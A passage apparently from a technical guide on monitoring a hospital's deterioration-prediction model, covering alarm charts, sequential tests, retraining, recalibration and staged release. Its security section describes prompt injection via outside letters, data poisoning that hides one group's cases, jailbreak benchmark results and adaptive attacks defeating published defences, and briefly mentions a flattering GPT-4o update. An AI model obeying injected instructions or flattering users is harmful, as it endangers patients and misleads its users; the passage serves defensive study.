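The total never goes below zero, so past good results cannot offset recent bad ones. Without this rule, one normal month of 500 true cases would take the total to about −13. If the miss rate then rose to 30%, it would take about 460 more cases, almost another month, for the total to return to zero.

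#### Choosing the alarm level

The hospital raises an alarm when the total reaches a chosen level. With a lower level, the hospital detects a decline sooner but gets more false alarms. The table shows approximate averages, assuming the hospital labels all 500 true cases each month. The times exclude the wait for labels.

| Alarm level | Time between false alarms | True cases needed to detect a 30% miss rate | Time to detect it |
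|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 weeks | 80 | 5 days |
| 4 | 5 months | 115 | 7 days |
| 5 | 14 months | 150 | 9 days |
| 6 | 3 years | 185 | 11 days |

Raising the level by one delays detection by about two days and makes false alarms about a third as frequent. During those two days, the model misses three or four more patients than it would have at its earlier miss rate. But staff who have investigated a false alarm every few weeks may respond slowly to a real one, so a level of 5 seems reasonable here.

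These are averages, and individual waits vary widely. At level 5, the chance of a false alarm in the first three months is still about one in five. Detection is also much slower if the hospital labels only a random 2,180 admissions a month. It would then find about 109 true cases a month and need about six weeks to collect 150.

Published charts differ in how they balance fast detection against false alarms. Steiner and colleagues chose a level of 4.5 for the surgical unit, which gave a false alarm about every 9,600 patients, or nine years. *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026) reports an average detection time of five days and 293 days between false alarms for AI that reads mammograms. These figures apply to a sudden change of 1.5 standard deviations in the model's rate of negative results. A smaller change would take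 longer to detect.

#### Adjusting for the mix of patients

Steiner and colleagues also adjusted the weights for each patient's risk before the operation. On their chart for detecting a doubling of the odds of death, the death of one of the lowest-risk patients added 0.67, while the death of a much sicker patient added 0.26. This adjustment makes comparisons between surgeons fairer. Trainee surgeons lost 2.5% of their patients, compared with 6.6% overall, but they operated on simpler cases and a senior surgeon took over if serious difficulties arose.

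The invented hospital should be careful about copying this. The model misses a larger share of patients who speak little of the hospital's language, so the hospital could set a higher expected miss rate for them. Sensitivity fell to 74%, below its limit, when the hospital took over the clinic and admitted more of these patients. The adjusted chart would still have stayed near zero, because the model did no worse than before within each group. An adjusted chart helps to show whether the model has changed, but the hospital needs the unadjusted one to find out whether the model is still good enough for its current patients.

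A fixed alarm level can also give quite different false-alarm rates for different mixes of patients. *Dynamic Probability Control Limits for Risk-Adjusted Bernoulli Cumulative Sum Charts* (2015) addresses this by recalculating the level for each patient.

### Tests that stay valid however often staff look

A cumulative sum chart will give a false alarm if it runs for long enough. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents a test with a stronger guarantee. If the error rate has not risen by more than a tolerated amount, the chance that the test ever raises an alarm is at most, say, 5%, even if staff check the results after every patient for years.

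The user first calculates an upper bound on the error rate from the acceptance test. As new labels arrive, the user updates a lower bound on the current error rate, which is loose enough to hold across all checks simultaneously. The monitoring test raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the tolerance. It requires no assumption about the kind of shift, and labels can arrive late and in batches.

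A small acceptance test makes this method insensitive. The hospital's model missed 40 of 200 true cases, so the upper bound on its old miss rate is about 25.5%. With a tolerance of five points, the hospital would raise an alarm only once it was confident that the miss rate exceeded 30.5%. A rise from 20% to 30% would probably never trigger the alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow a fixed limit, which suits the hospital better because it has already decided that a miss rate above 25% is unacceptable.

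A simplified version with this fixed limit works like a series of bets. Staff start with an imaginary stake of 1, multiply it by 1.2 after each miss and by 0.933 after each catch, and raise an alarm if it reaches 20. These multipliers come from comparing a miss rate of 30% with one of 25%. If the true rate is 25% or less, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. At a miss rate of 30%, the stake reaches 20 after about 480 true cases, or a month, and at 40% it takes about 100 cases. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also finds that the expected delay shrinks as the harm grows.

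The cumulative sum chart needed only about 150 cases to detect the 30% rate, mainly because it compares 30% with 20% instead of with the limit of 25%. A hospital that wants early warning of any decline would prefer the chart, but one that plans to switch off the model after an alarm may prefer the slower test, which requires evidence that the model has broken the limit.

The betting test can also be slow to detect a rise in errors after a good period, because its stake shrinks while the miss rate is low. The chart avoids this problem by never going below zero. After one good month at a miss rate of 20%, the stake would be less than a ten-thousandth of its starting value. If the miss rate then rose to 30%, the stake would take about three months to return to 1. The usual solution is to start a new test every month and raise an alarm when any of them reaches its threshold. This weakens the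 guarantee, because each new test adds its own chance of a false alarm. Xu uses monthly restarts at the 5% level and gives an average of at least 20 months before a false alarm.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested their method on images they had altered. A network that read handwritten digits became consistently much worse only when the digits were moved off-centre, arguably the mildest change to a human eye. *Who Drifted* compares a test of this type with a standard detector tuned to avoid false alarms. The standard detector found a subtle change in an AI judge in only 8% of runs on one dataset and 40% on the other, while the new test found all the changes and stayed within its false-alarm limit. The new test's developers made the comparison themselves, so independent results would be more convincing.

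### The proposal to make statistical monitoring standard

Dolin and colleagues argue that developers and hospitals should routinely use tests with known error rates to monitor AI in digital health. They describe current monitoring as manual, sporadic and reactive, and warn that patients may already have suffered serious harm by the time clinicians notice a decline in the AI's performance. They point out that the FDA and NIST emphasise monitoring after release.

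Dolin and colleagues would first test whether the data had changed, and test the model's performance only if they found a change. Performance tests can check whether performance has fallen more than a chosen margin below the baseline, or whether it is below a fixed minimum. The hospital would then look for the patients most affected, collect labels for them and recalibrate the model. To reduce the number of labels needed, Dolin and colleagues suggest choosing the most informative patients, such as those about whom the model is most uncertain.

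They prefer this to a model that continually updates itself, because such a model needs frequent labels, has no fixed version to audit and may learn from random fluctuations. Another advantage of formal tests is that the hospital has to decide, before it sees the results, how large a decline it will tolerate.

The main problem with both performance tests is that the model counts as acceptable until the data show otherwise, so a hospital that collects few labels will rarely find a problem. If sensitivity has fallen to 70% and the hospital tests it against the 75% limit with 109 true cases, it will miss the breach about two times in three. Failing to find a decline does not demonstrate sustained performance, although Dolin and colleagues describe the test against the baseline as useful for that purpose. The hospital could instead require evidence that sensitivity is above 75%. If the true figure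 is 80%, it would need about 440 true cases to have an 80% chance of obtaining that evidence. Collecting the extra cases seems justified for a model that affects patients' safety.

Testing the data first is also risky, because a test on many inputs at once may miss a harmful change, and the hospital would then never test performance. A hospital that already has labels should test performance whatever the data test shows. Choosing patients the model is uncertain about also misses some errors, because it passes over patients whom the model confidently gets wrong.

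Dolin and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their tests assume that cases within each period are independent, and need more data when there are many inputs. They leave the causes of failures to future work, so the tests could not distinguish a worse model from one whose alarms had prevented deterioration. The proposal also excludes systems that write text.

### Declines in one group

The hypothetical model's sensitivity fell from 55% to 43% for patients who speak little of the hospital's language, but its overall sensitivity did not change, so a chart of misses across all patients would not have shown the drop.

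The hospital needs about 106 true cases from the smaller group to have an 80% chance of detecting this fall, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The group has 100 true cases a month, so the hospital waits about a month if it labels everyone. If it reviews 2,180 random admissions a month, it finds only about 22 of these cases and waits almost five months. In that time the model would miss about 60 more of these patients than at the old rate. The hospital can shorten the wait by reviewing more of this group's records and weighting the results, as it did for patients near the cutoff.

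Some methods are slow to detect a change that affects only some cases. Farran's monitor, which tests whether predicted probabilities still match outcomes as well as they used to, took substantially longer to detect drift that affected only part of the range of inputs. Dolin and colleagues propose a test that compares patients' characteristics together with whether each prediction was correct. This test can detect a decline that doesn't show up in the average, but it can also raise an alarm when the patients have become older, even if the model is as accurate as before at each age.

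Testing many groups brings back false alarms. With ten separate groups and a 5% test for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Searching for the group with the largest decline, which Dolin and colleagues also suggest, needs even more care. If the hospital compared 20 groups with 50 true cases each, and the model's true sensitivity was 80% in all of them, the worst group would show a sensitivity of about 69% on average. The hospital should therefore treat the worst group's result in one month as a reason to suspect a decline, and test for it in the next month's patients.

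## Keeping the system secure as attacks change

The hospital uses its tests and charts to find errors that occur by accident. A miss rate measured in March is still a fair guide in April if the patients and their care have stayed much the same, because patients do not choose their blood results to get past the model. An attacker chooses the input for that purpose, can change it after a failure and try again, and can share whatever works.

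Suppose a filter stops 99% of the attacks in a test collection. If each new attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting past it, an attacker who made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers may do better because they learn from their failures. After one success they can reuse the same input, and the 99% figure doesn't measure how often that input will work.

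A security test can go out of date when someone finds a new attack, even if the system and its ordinary users stay the same. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's current classification of attacks on AI, warns that evaluations measure weaknesses at a particular moment and may miss those that an attacker with more time, money or luck would find.

Attackers can also build on each other's work. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of making four leading models reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates ranged from $58 to more than $14,000. Some of the successful methods used material from public forums and code repositories. FAR.AI found no universal method against the two strongest models, but warns that this result covers only the attacks it tried.

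How quickly a system becomes less secure also depends on who would gain from attacking it. Few people have a reason to fool the invented hospital's deterioration model, but people constantly try to fool systems that control access to money. Vassilev and colleagues report that in the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the checks that several US states used for unemployment benefits.

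### The attacks a deployed system faces

NIST sorts attacks by the kind of system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. Attackers may want to make a system unusable, make it give wrong results, or extract private information from it. With systems that generate text or images, they may also want to get past restrictions on harmful use. The table gives the main types of attack, with examples from the invented hospital.

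| Attack | How it works | Possible effect in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Someone alters an input so that a predictive model gets it wrong | A false reading keeps a very sick patient below the cutoff |
| Direct prompting | A user writes a request meant to get a language model past its restrictions | The model reveals details from another patient's notes |
| Indirect prompt injection | Someone hides instructions in content that a language model reads | A letter from outside makes the model leave an allergy out of its summary |
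| Poisoning | Someone corrupts the training data or the model | The retrained model misses more patients in one group |
| Supply-chain attack | Someone tampers with a model, data or software before the hospital obtains it | A downloaded model behaves normally until a certain phrase appears |
| Privacy attack | Someone questions a model to learn about its training data | An outsider finds out that a particular person was a patient |

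Indirect prompt injection is hard to prevent because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on through the same channel. The victim is often the user, who may not know that the material contained instructions. Supply-chain attacks are hard to detect because, although engineers can often inspect open-source software for weaknesses, they may not be able to find one in the millions or billions of numbers that make up a model.

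Attackers do not need advanced methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study that found 100 samples altered by attackers among 4,600 that a commercial detector of fake web pages had marked as uncertain. In every case, the attackers had used fairly simple methods to mislead the detector. The hospital also faces ordinary computer crime, such as stolen passwords, which the NIST classification leaves to other guidance.

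### Safety ratings under attack

Models that behave safely in ordinary use often do worse when users try to get them past their safety restrictions, which is called jailbreaking. Stanford HAI reports this finding in the 2026 AI Index, based on tests of jailbreak resistance by MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks.

For the text-only test, MLCommons gave 39 systems 1,200 prompts in 12 hazard categories. It measured each system's safety score, the percentage of replies that broke no safety rule, first under normal conditions and then with jailbreak techniques. The same language model judged the replies in both tests. The five grades run from Poor to Excellent.

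According to MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, 35 of the 39 systems received a lower grade under attack, 29 of them by one grade and six by two. Three systems were graded Very Good in normal use, but none was graded above Good under attack. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports that safety scores fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points, and by 25.3 points for five systems that also accept images.

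Stanford HAI says in one place that performance fell for all the models and in another that it fell for nearly all of them, probably because it mixes scores with grades. MLCommons reports that every system did worse under attack than in normal use, so the scores of the four that kept their grade seem to have dropped by less than a full grade.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The benchmark is a draft, covers only English and allows the attacker only one message. The judge's error rate was 17.1% for passing unsafe replies and 29.7% for failing safe ones. These errors should partly cancel out in the comparison, unless the attacks also made the replies harder to judge.

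Single-message tests can also be a poor guide to how a model handles attacks in a longer conversation. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 models both ways. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7% of the time with one message and 24.7% over several. For Gemini 3 Pro the rate rose from 18.1% to 73.4%, but for Nova Lite it fell by 35 percentage points. A buyer whose staff will hold conversations with a model therefore needs results from multi-message tests.

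### Defences against attackers who adapt

MLCommons used the same attacks on every system. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, typically after testing with a fixed set of old attacks or general-purpose attack software. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

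Two defences that change the wording or layout of the prompt let through as few as 1% of a standard set of attacks, but more than 95% of attacks adapted to beat them. For a model trained to resist injected instructions, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Against adapted attacks, three of four filters failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth failed 71% of the time. Another defence failed 76% of the time against an attacker who did not know how it worked and 95% against one who did, so keeping the design secret helped only a little.

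Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants, who together broke every defence they faced. On a selected set of tasks, at least one participant succeeded on every task, while an automated search succeeded on 69%. Counting a defence as broken if any one participant succeeds is a strict standard, but it is fair where attackers share their methods.

The study does not show what resources these attacks would require in practice. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and when attacking filters, they let the attack software see how confident the filter was. They accept that filters can still stop unsophisticated attackers. The researchers include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one of the filters they broke is a Google product, so they had little commercial reason to exaggerate.

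Vassilev and colleagues describe defences with a mathematical proof that a predictive model's answer will not change if someone alters the input by less than a certain amount. But these methods need more computing power, cover only limited alterations and tend to make the model less accurate. For language models, however, Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt will trigger that behaviour.

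### Routine security work

If no one can guarantee that a language model will resist manipulation, the hospital has to limit what a manipulated model could do. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that system designers assume the model will produce malicious output if attackers can reach it.

The hospital starts with an inventory of its models, datasets, software libraries and suppliers. For each system it records what the system can read, what it can do and who can change it. When someone publishes a weakness in a library, staff can check within minutes whether the hospital uses that library. Recording who can change each system guards against insiders, such as the rogue employees whom xAI blamed for changes to Grok's system prompt. Requiring a second person to approve every change to a prompt would make such tampering harder.

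The next defence is to limit what a model is permitted to do. The software accepts only "yes" or "no" from the rented model that reads nurses' notes, so a hidden instruction could cause a serious error, such as a wrong answer about a patient's confusion, but could not make the model send records to a stranger. That would be possible if the model could also send email. Such a limit does not depend on the model detecting an attack, so it stays effective longer than a filter, provided that the software enforcing it has no faults. Vassilev and colleagues also suggest using several models with different permissions, so that the one reading outside letters has no access to patients' records. However, a restricted system can do less useful work.

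The hospital logs requests, the documents the model read, the actions it took and any change to its settings. Staff check the logs for signs of misuse, such as one account making many requests that the model refuses. A cap on daily requests gives staff more time to notice misuse. With a limit of 20 a day, someone who needs 300 attempts would take 15 days from a single account. The cap may also get in the way of honest users. The logs contain patients' details, so the hospital has to protect them.

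The hospital repeats its security tests after every change to a model, prompt, tool or setting, because even one setting can affect how often attacks succeed. Cisco found that switching on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of attacks spread over several messages by 45 percentage points. The hospital also needs to test at regular intervals when it has changed nothing, because the attacks will have changed. Rerunning a saved collection of known attacks shows whether an old weakness has returned. To find new weaknesses, the hospital needs people who know how the defences work to try to get past them, which is called red teaming. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) criticises such exercises for concentrating on the model and neglecting the system around it. The hospital's exercises should also cover the software, the permissions and the staff.

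Finally, the hospital needs an address where staff and outsiders can report weaknesses, and a named person who reads the reports and can switch off a permission the same day. This is useful whether or not the law requires the hospital to report incidents itself.

### Corrupted data in routine retraining

Retraining keeps a model up to date, but it also gives attackers a chance to influence what the model learns. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of software that detects attacks on industrial plants. Operators often retrain it on recent sensor data because the plant's normal readings drift. An attacker who feeds in false readings during retraining can teach the software to treat a later attack as normal.

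Suppose the invented hospital retrains its deterioration model every three months on the latest 30,000 admissions. Of the 1,500 patients who deteriorated, 300 speak little of the hospital's language. An intruder with a stolen login changes 60 of these 300 records to show that the patient stayed well. The changes affect 0.2% of all the records but hide a fifth of the group's true cases. If the retrained model then catches 35 of the group's 100 cases a month instead of 55, overall sensitivity falls from 80% to 76%.

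If the hospital tests the new model on records with the same corruption, it will see an even smaller fall. About 20 of the 100 cases will have the wrong label, and if the model misses them, the test will count its answers as correct. The model will appear to catch 380 of 480 cases, or 79%. The hospital would probably attribute this one-point drop to chance.

The hospital can protect itself by keeping a test set that the people and software supplying the training data cannot alter. The set becomes outdated, so doctors have to add recent cases they have checked against the original records. The hospital can also log every change to an outcome and look for unusual patterns, such as one account editing many old records. Vassilev and colleagues describe a method that tests how training records affect the model's accuracy and leaves out those that reduce it. This method also needs trustworthy test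 cases.

Standard measures usually reveal poisoning that damages a model's performance for everyone, but poisoning aimed at a few cases or one group is much harder to find. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that no defence can always prevent this targeted poisoning. The hospital should therefore keep the previous model and its training data, so that it can compare the old and new models group by group.

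### Repairing now or testing first

Suppose the rented model also summarises letters from outside clinics and can send email. A researcher reports that text hidden in a letter can make the model email patients' details to a stranger. The supplier offers a new version that resists this attack. Normally the hospital would test a new version on its 500 labelled notes, which takes an hour, and then run a two-week silent trial.

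While the hospital waits, attackers can still exploit the weakness. If the chance of an attack were 1% a day, the chance of at least one in two weeks would be about 13%. But installing the new version at once could cause regressions. The model reads about 333 notes a day and gets about 300 right. If the new version got 2% of those 300 wrong, it would make about six new mistakes a day, or 84 in two weeks, and in some of those cases nobody would follow up a patient's confusion. The hospital can only guess at the daily chance of an attack, and it has no common unit for comparing leaked records with missed confusion. NIST does not recommend how much risk to accept, because this depends on the use.

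Often the hospital can avoid the choice by restricting the system while it tests the repair. It can withdraw the model's permission to send email and stop giving it outside letters. If 40 letters arrive a day and a nurse spends five minutes on each, this adds a little over three hours of work a day. The old version can keep reading notes written by hospital staff. OpenAI took a similar quick first step with its flattering GPT-4o update, changing the system prompt before it began the slower rollback, although no attacker was involved.

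If the hospital can neither contain the weakness nor do without the system, it should run the one-hour test and install the repair. The old version was right about 450 of the 500 notes. If the new version also gets all 450 right, its regression rate on such notes is probably below 0.7%, since a higher rate would produce a perfect result less than 5% of the time. The hospital can then run the old version silently, with no permissions, beside the new one and have nurses read the notes on which the two versions disagree.

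A hurried repair is less useful if it blocks only the exact attack that was reported. Nasr and colleagues broke several defences that developers had trained on known attacks. Testers should try variations on the reported attack before the hospital accepts a repair that causes regressions.

When several weaknesses are open at once, Majumdar and colleagues advise organisations to rank them by risk, repair them and check that each repair has not caused a new problem. They add that an organisation need not deal with every risk its testers find. The hospital could start with weaknesses that someone is already exploiting, then turn to those that outsiders can reach without a login, and then to the rest in order of the harm they could do. If the hospital has contained a weakness by withdrawing a permission, the repair can wait for the full tests. The hospital should record which restriction belongs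 to which weakness, because rolling back to the old version would reopen the weakness and the hospital would have to restore the restriction.

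## Responding to a decline: recalibrate, retrain, roll back or withdraw

When the invented hospital's chart of misses raises an alarm, staff know only that the model has probably begun to miss more patients, whereas someone who reports a security weakness can usually describe it. The staff have to confirm the alarm, limit the harm, find the cause, choose a remedy, test it, release it in stages and record what they did. Some of these steps overlap, because the hospital shouldn't wait for certainty before protecting patients.

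### Confirming the alarm and limiting the harm

At an alarm level of 5, the chart gives a false alarm about once every 14 months. After an alarm, a second doctor therefore rereads the records of the missed patients to check for labelling mistakes, which can look like a decline. Staff then measure sensitivity on patients admitted after the alarm, because retesting the same patients would count again any chance misses that may have set it off. If the hospital labels everyone, it admits the 109 true cases it needs in about a week and has their labels two weeks later. If sensitivity has fallen to 70%, the model misses about 35 more patients in those three weeks than it would have at 80%.

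The hospital can reduce that number at once by lowering the cutoff. The hospital's specificity limit of 88% allows about 190 more false alarms a month, or six a day. Lowering the cutoff helps if the missed patients score just below it, but does little if a fault has given very sick patients low scores. In that case, nurses should check everyone on the affected wards.

### Finding the cause

Staff can narrow down the cause by rerunning the saved acceptance-test records through the live system. If the scores differ from the old ones, the model or its software has changed. If they are identical, the cause probably lies in the new patients, their records or their care. Staff then sort the missed patients by ward, admission date and language, and compare the pattern with the hospital's list of recent changes. Leest and colleagues also recommend checking the error logs of the data feeds and the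 age of stored values.

| What staff find | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Saved records get worse scores after an update | Bad update | Roll back |
| One ward's blood results are missing | Broken data feed | Repair the feed and rescore the patients |
| Sensitivity and specificity hold, but predicted risks are too high | Prevalence shift | Recalibrate |
| Patients with the same record now have a different risk, and the change varies between groups | Concept shift | Retrain |
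| The hospital admits more patients of a kind the model handles badly | Input shift | Retrain with more such patients, or have nurses screen them |

If no remedy brings the error rates back within the accepted limits, the hospital withdraws the model.

The wrong remedy can add a second fault. When the laboratory renamed a blood test, the software filled in average values for one ward. A model retrained on those records would have learned that patients with average results often deteriorate, and its predictions would have become unreliable again as soon as someone repaired the feed.

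The cause of a decline may also lie outside the data. Guan and colleagues describe a pneumonia model that failed at a new hospital because that hospital had a different policy on admission to intensive care. They also describe H-LLM, an experimental system in which a language model proposes causes and matching remedies. In tests on healthcare and finance data, it raised fewer false alarms than earlier methods. Its proposals could give staff a list of things to check, but someone still has to ask clinicians whether their practices have changed.

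### Recalibrating after a prevalence shift

When deterioration falls from 5% to 2% of admissions at the end of a winter epidemic, the model's predicted risks become too high. The hospital can correct each risk without retraining the model:

new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds)

A patient with a predicted risk of 30% has old odds of 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.429. The prevalence odds have fallen from 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.0526 to 0.02 / 0.98 = 0.0204, and the ratio of new to old is 0.388. Multiplying the patient's old odds by this ratio gives new odds of 0.166, and the corrected risk is 0.166 / 1.166, or about 14%. By the same formula, a risk of 10% becomes 4% and a risk of 60% becomes 37%.

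The formula follows from Bayes' theorem, by which a patient's odds of deteriorating are the prevalence odds multiplied by P(x | deteriorates) / P(x | does not deteriorate). The correction is valid only if the old risks were calibrated and this ratio has stayed the same, which means that patients who deteriorate look as they did before, and so do patients who stay well. The formula would give wrong risks, for example, if deterioration became rarer because the hospital began to admit people for routine procedures. Once labels arrive, staff can check whether the corrected risks are calibrated.

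The hospital also needs a good estimate of the new prevalence. If it reviews 1,000 random admissions and finds 20 true cases, the 95% interval runs from about 1.1% to 2.9%, and the corrected risk for the patient in the example could be from 9% to 19%. Reviewing a full month of admissions would narrow that range to between 13% and 16%.

Recalibration changes patients' predicted risks but not their ranking, so the hospital must decide whether to change its cutoff. If the old cutoff was 10%, moving it to 4% would flag the same patients as before. Leaving it at 10% would flag only those whose old predicted risk was above 22%, which would spare the nurses many false alarms but miss more true cases. If the deterioration rate returns to 5% the next winter, the hospital must remove the correction, or a patient with a true risk of 30% will appear to have a risk of 14%.

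More flexible recalibration can also stretch or compress the range of predicted risks, which helps when a model's high predictions are too high and its low ones too low. Recalibration is often enough. Guan and colleagues cite a comparison of five ways to update a clinical model, in which simple recalibration often did as well as more complex methods. Another study they cite found that most cases needed only recalibration and that full retraining was needed only after major shifts. But recalibration cannot fix a model that ranks patients' risks in the wrong order.

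### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

After a concept shift, the model has to learn a new relation between records and outcomes. When the hospital began to count emergency oxygen as deterioration, only the definition changed, so doctors could relabel old records and retrain the model at once. If a new treatment had changed patients' actual risks, the hospital would have had to wait for new outcomes before retraining the model.

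Many organisations retrain on fixed dates whether or not anything has changed, while others wait for an alarm. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, compared the two approaches in 3,933 simulated runs, each with a limited number of retrainings. The table gives percentage accuracy on artificial data after the change, for models that stayed fixed between retrainings.

| Policy | Abrupt change | Gradual change | Change that keeps reversing |
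|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3 | 71.2 | 56.0 |
| Alarm when recent errors pass a threshold | 61.8 | 61.4 | 60.1 |
| Alarm from a statistical change detector | 61.4 | 55.2 | 57.8 |
| No retraining | 48.9 | 50.1 | 52.5 |

Scheduled retraining clearly worked better than alarm-triggered retraining after abrupt and gradual changes. Alarm-triggered retraining did slightly better when the change kept reversing, but the difference could be due to chance. The threshold alarm used up most of its retrainings before the change happened, and the detector often missed gradual changes.

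Part of this result comes from a poorly chosen alarm threshold. It was set at an error rate of 27% over the last 200 cases, when the normal rate was about 24%. Chance alone moves a 200-case average by about three percentage points, so we would expect frequent false alarms. Dasari's results are good evidence against retraining in response to a noisy alarm, but weaker evidence against retraining in response to a chart with a carefully chosen threshold. The experiments also used a simple linear model and gave it every label immediately, which no hospital can do.

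Dasari found that models updated slightly after every new case did about as well without full retraining. This approach also depends on immediate labels, and it leaves the hospital without a fixed version to test.

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to simulate ways of updating a model that predicted deaths within two weeks. Updating the model when a detector found a shift in the data worked better than updating it at fixed intervals. The researchers report that during the COVID-19 pandemic the updated model's AUC was 0.44 higher than that of an unchanged one, but this figure is probably a mistake. AUC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, little better than guessing, although the original model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the diagnosis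 groups they describe. The direction of the result is therefore more trustworthy than its size.

#### What retraining costs

Retraining less often saves computing time and energy. In *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining*, Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues (2025) studied models that predict failures of disks and computing jobs. They found that retraining only when a detector flagged a change in the data took up to 40% less energy than retraining on a fixed schedule, but the saving depended heavily on the detector.

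Models that forecast retail sales may not need frequent retraining. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting*, tested ten kinds of model on two large sets of sales records and found that retraining them less often left forecasts about as accurate. A follow-up, *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025), found that it also cut computing costs by up to 75% and made forecasts more stable. These models learn from thousands of products at once, which may make them less sensitive to changes in any one product, an advantage that a hospital model predicting a single outcome doesn't have.

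Valli and Ji (2026) report a larger saving, but with much weaker evidence. In *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, they trained a program to decide when to update a model that predicts late flights. The program used 88.3% less updating time than a fixed schedule, and the model's F1 score, which combines positive predictive value and sensitivity, was higher (0.21 against 0.17). But about 17.5% of the flights were late, so predicting that every flight would be late would have scored about 0.30. The experiment therefore shows little about when to retrain a model that works.

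*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) weighs the cost of retraining against the cost of errors. For the invented hospital, computing costs matter less than labels, tests and missed patients. If the model's sensitivity falls by half a point a month and retraining fully restores it, a year without retraining leads to about 195 more missed patients than a constant sensitivity of 80% would. Retraining after six months cuts this to 105, and retraining every three months cuts it to 60. The first retraining therefore prevents 90 misses, and the two more needed for a quarterly schedule prevent another 45 between them.

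Because the hospital cannot know in advance how fast the model will decline, a reasonable policy is to set a latest date for retraining, say one year after release, and to retrain earlier if labels confirm a decline and its cause calls for retraining. Dasari suggests studying such mixed policies but did not test them. Vela and colleagues warn against retraining only because the data have changed. A retrained model should replace the old one only if it does at least as well in tests.

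### How retraining can make a model worse

Retraining doesn't always restore performance, and in some circumstances it does damage. Víquez Segura repeatedly retrained models of avocado sales and taxi demand on growing datasets and found that this only partly relieved the decline.

Retraining on too little new data can make a model less accurate. In Dasari's tests on loans, a model that learned from each case was right 71.5% of the time without full retraining and 70.2% with scheduled full retraining, because each full retraining used a small set of recent loans and discarded what the model had learned from older ones. A month at the invented hospital supplies 500 true cases, but only 100 are patients who speak little of the hospital's language. A model retrained on that month alone could easily learn patterns in this group that arose by chance. Training for longer on the same records doesn't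 solve the problem. Subasri and colleagues found that doing so at each update made their model fit the new data too closely and lose what it had learned before.

The model's own alarms can also distort the labels. When alarms lead to early treatment that saves patients, a model retrained on those cases learns to give similar patients low risks. Guan and colleagues describe a study of intensive care records in which repeated updates could raise the share of false alarms while the AUC looked stable. Retraining on the full history was more robust than updating on recent data alone. The invented hospital should therefore keep its records from before the release, when no alarm influenced treatment.

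A third danger is that retraining makes the model worse at recognising rare cases. Suppose 12 patients a year deteriorate because of a rare hormone disorder. A model retrained on three months of records will see only about three of them and may stop recognising the disorder. If it does, average sensitivity will barely change. Developers can mix old examples into the new training data or leave parts of the model unchanged. The hospital can also keep every past case of the disorder in a separate test set.

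After a concept shift, a model trained on the full history still learns the old relation from the old records. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues also found that training only on recent data used up to 25% less energy than training on the full history. When a new treatment has changed the risk for one disease, the hospital could drop the old records for that disease and keep the others.

### When staff have learned the old version's mistakes

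A retrained model that makes fewer errors can still lead to worse care. Suppose the invented model misses 100 patients a month, 40 of whom are on dialysis. Nurses have noticed that it often misses dialysis patients, so they watch them closely and catch 36 of the 40. They rely on the model for everyone else, so the other 60 go unnoticed along with 4 on dialysis, 64 in total. A new version catches all the dialysis patients but misses 75 patients who are not on dialysis, and the nurses don't catch them. Sensitivity has risen from 80% to 85%, but the number of unnoticed patients has risen from 64 to 75.

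In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal and colleagues (2019) tested this effect with people who worked through 150 rounds with an AI adviser. At round 75, the researchers replaced the adviser, which was right 80% of the time, with one that was right 85% of the time. The teams did better when the new adviser's errors fitted what people had learned about the old one, but worse than before when it made errors in new places. Performance later settled as people adjusted. The experiment is old and its task was artificial, but a hospital has good reason to worry about even a temporary drop.

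Developers can reduce the problem during training by adding a larger penalty for errors that the old version did not make. This makes the update more compatible with the old version but usually less accurate overall. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tried to improve this trade-off by adjusting the penalty to each user. In one test, eight ways of doing so changed the result by −6% to +10% on average, so personalization is not a reliable solution. It is simpler to show nurses examples of patients whom the old version caught and the new one misses, and to ask them to keep watching dialysis patients until they know the new version.

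### Releasing the new version in stages

Before release, the new version must pass the acceptance test on patients admitted after those in its training data. The limits for each kind of error and each patient group stay the same. Staff also compare the new version with the old one case by case and obtain a regulator's approval if the change requires it.

The hospital then runs the new version alongside the old one without showing the new version's alerts to staff. Both score the same patients, so a month with 500 true cases can reveal fairly small differences. But the comparison can unfairly favour the new version, because nurses respond only to the old version's alerts. When only the old version flags a patient, the nurse's response may prevent the predicted deterioration, and the alert is then recorded as a false alarm. Patients flagged only by the new version get no such response, and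 if they deteriorate, its predictions are recorded as correct.

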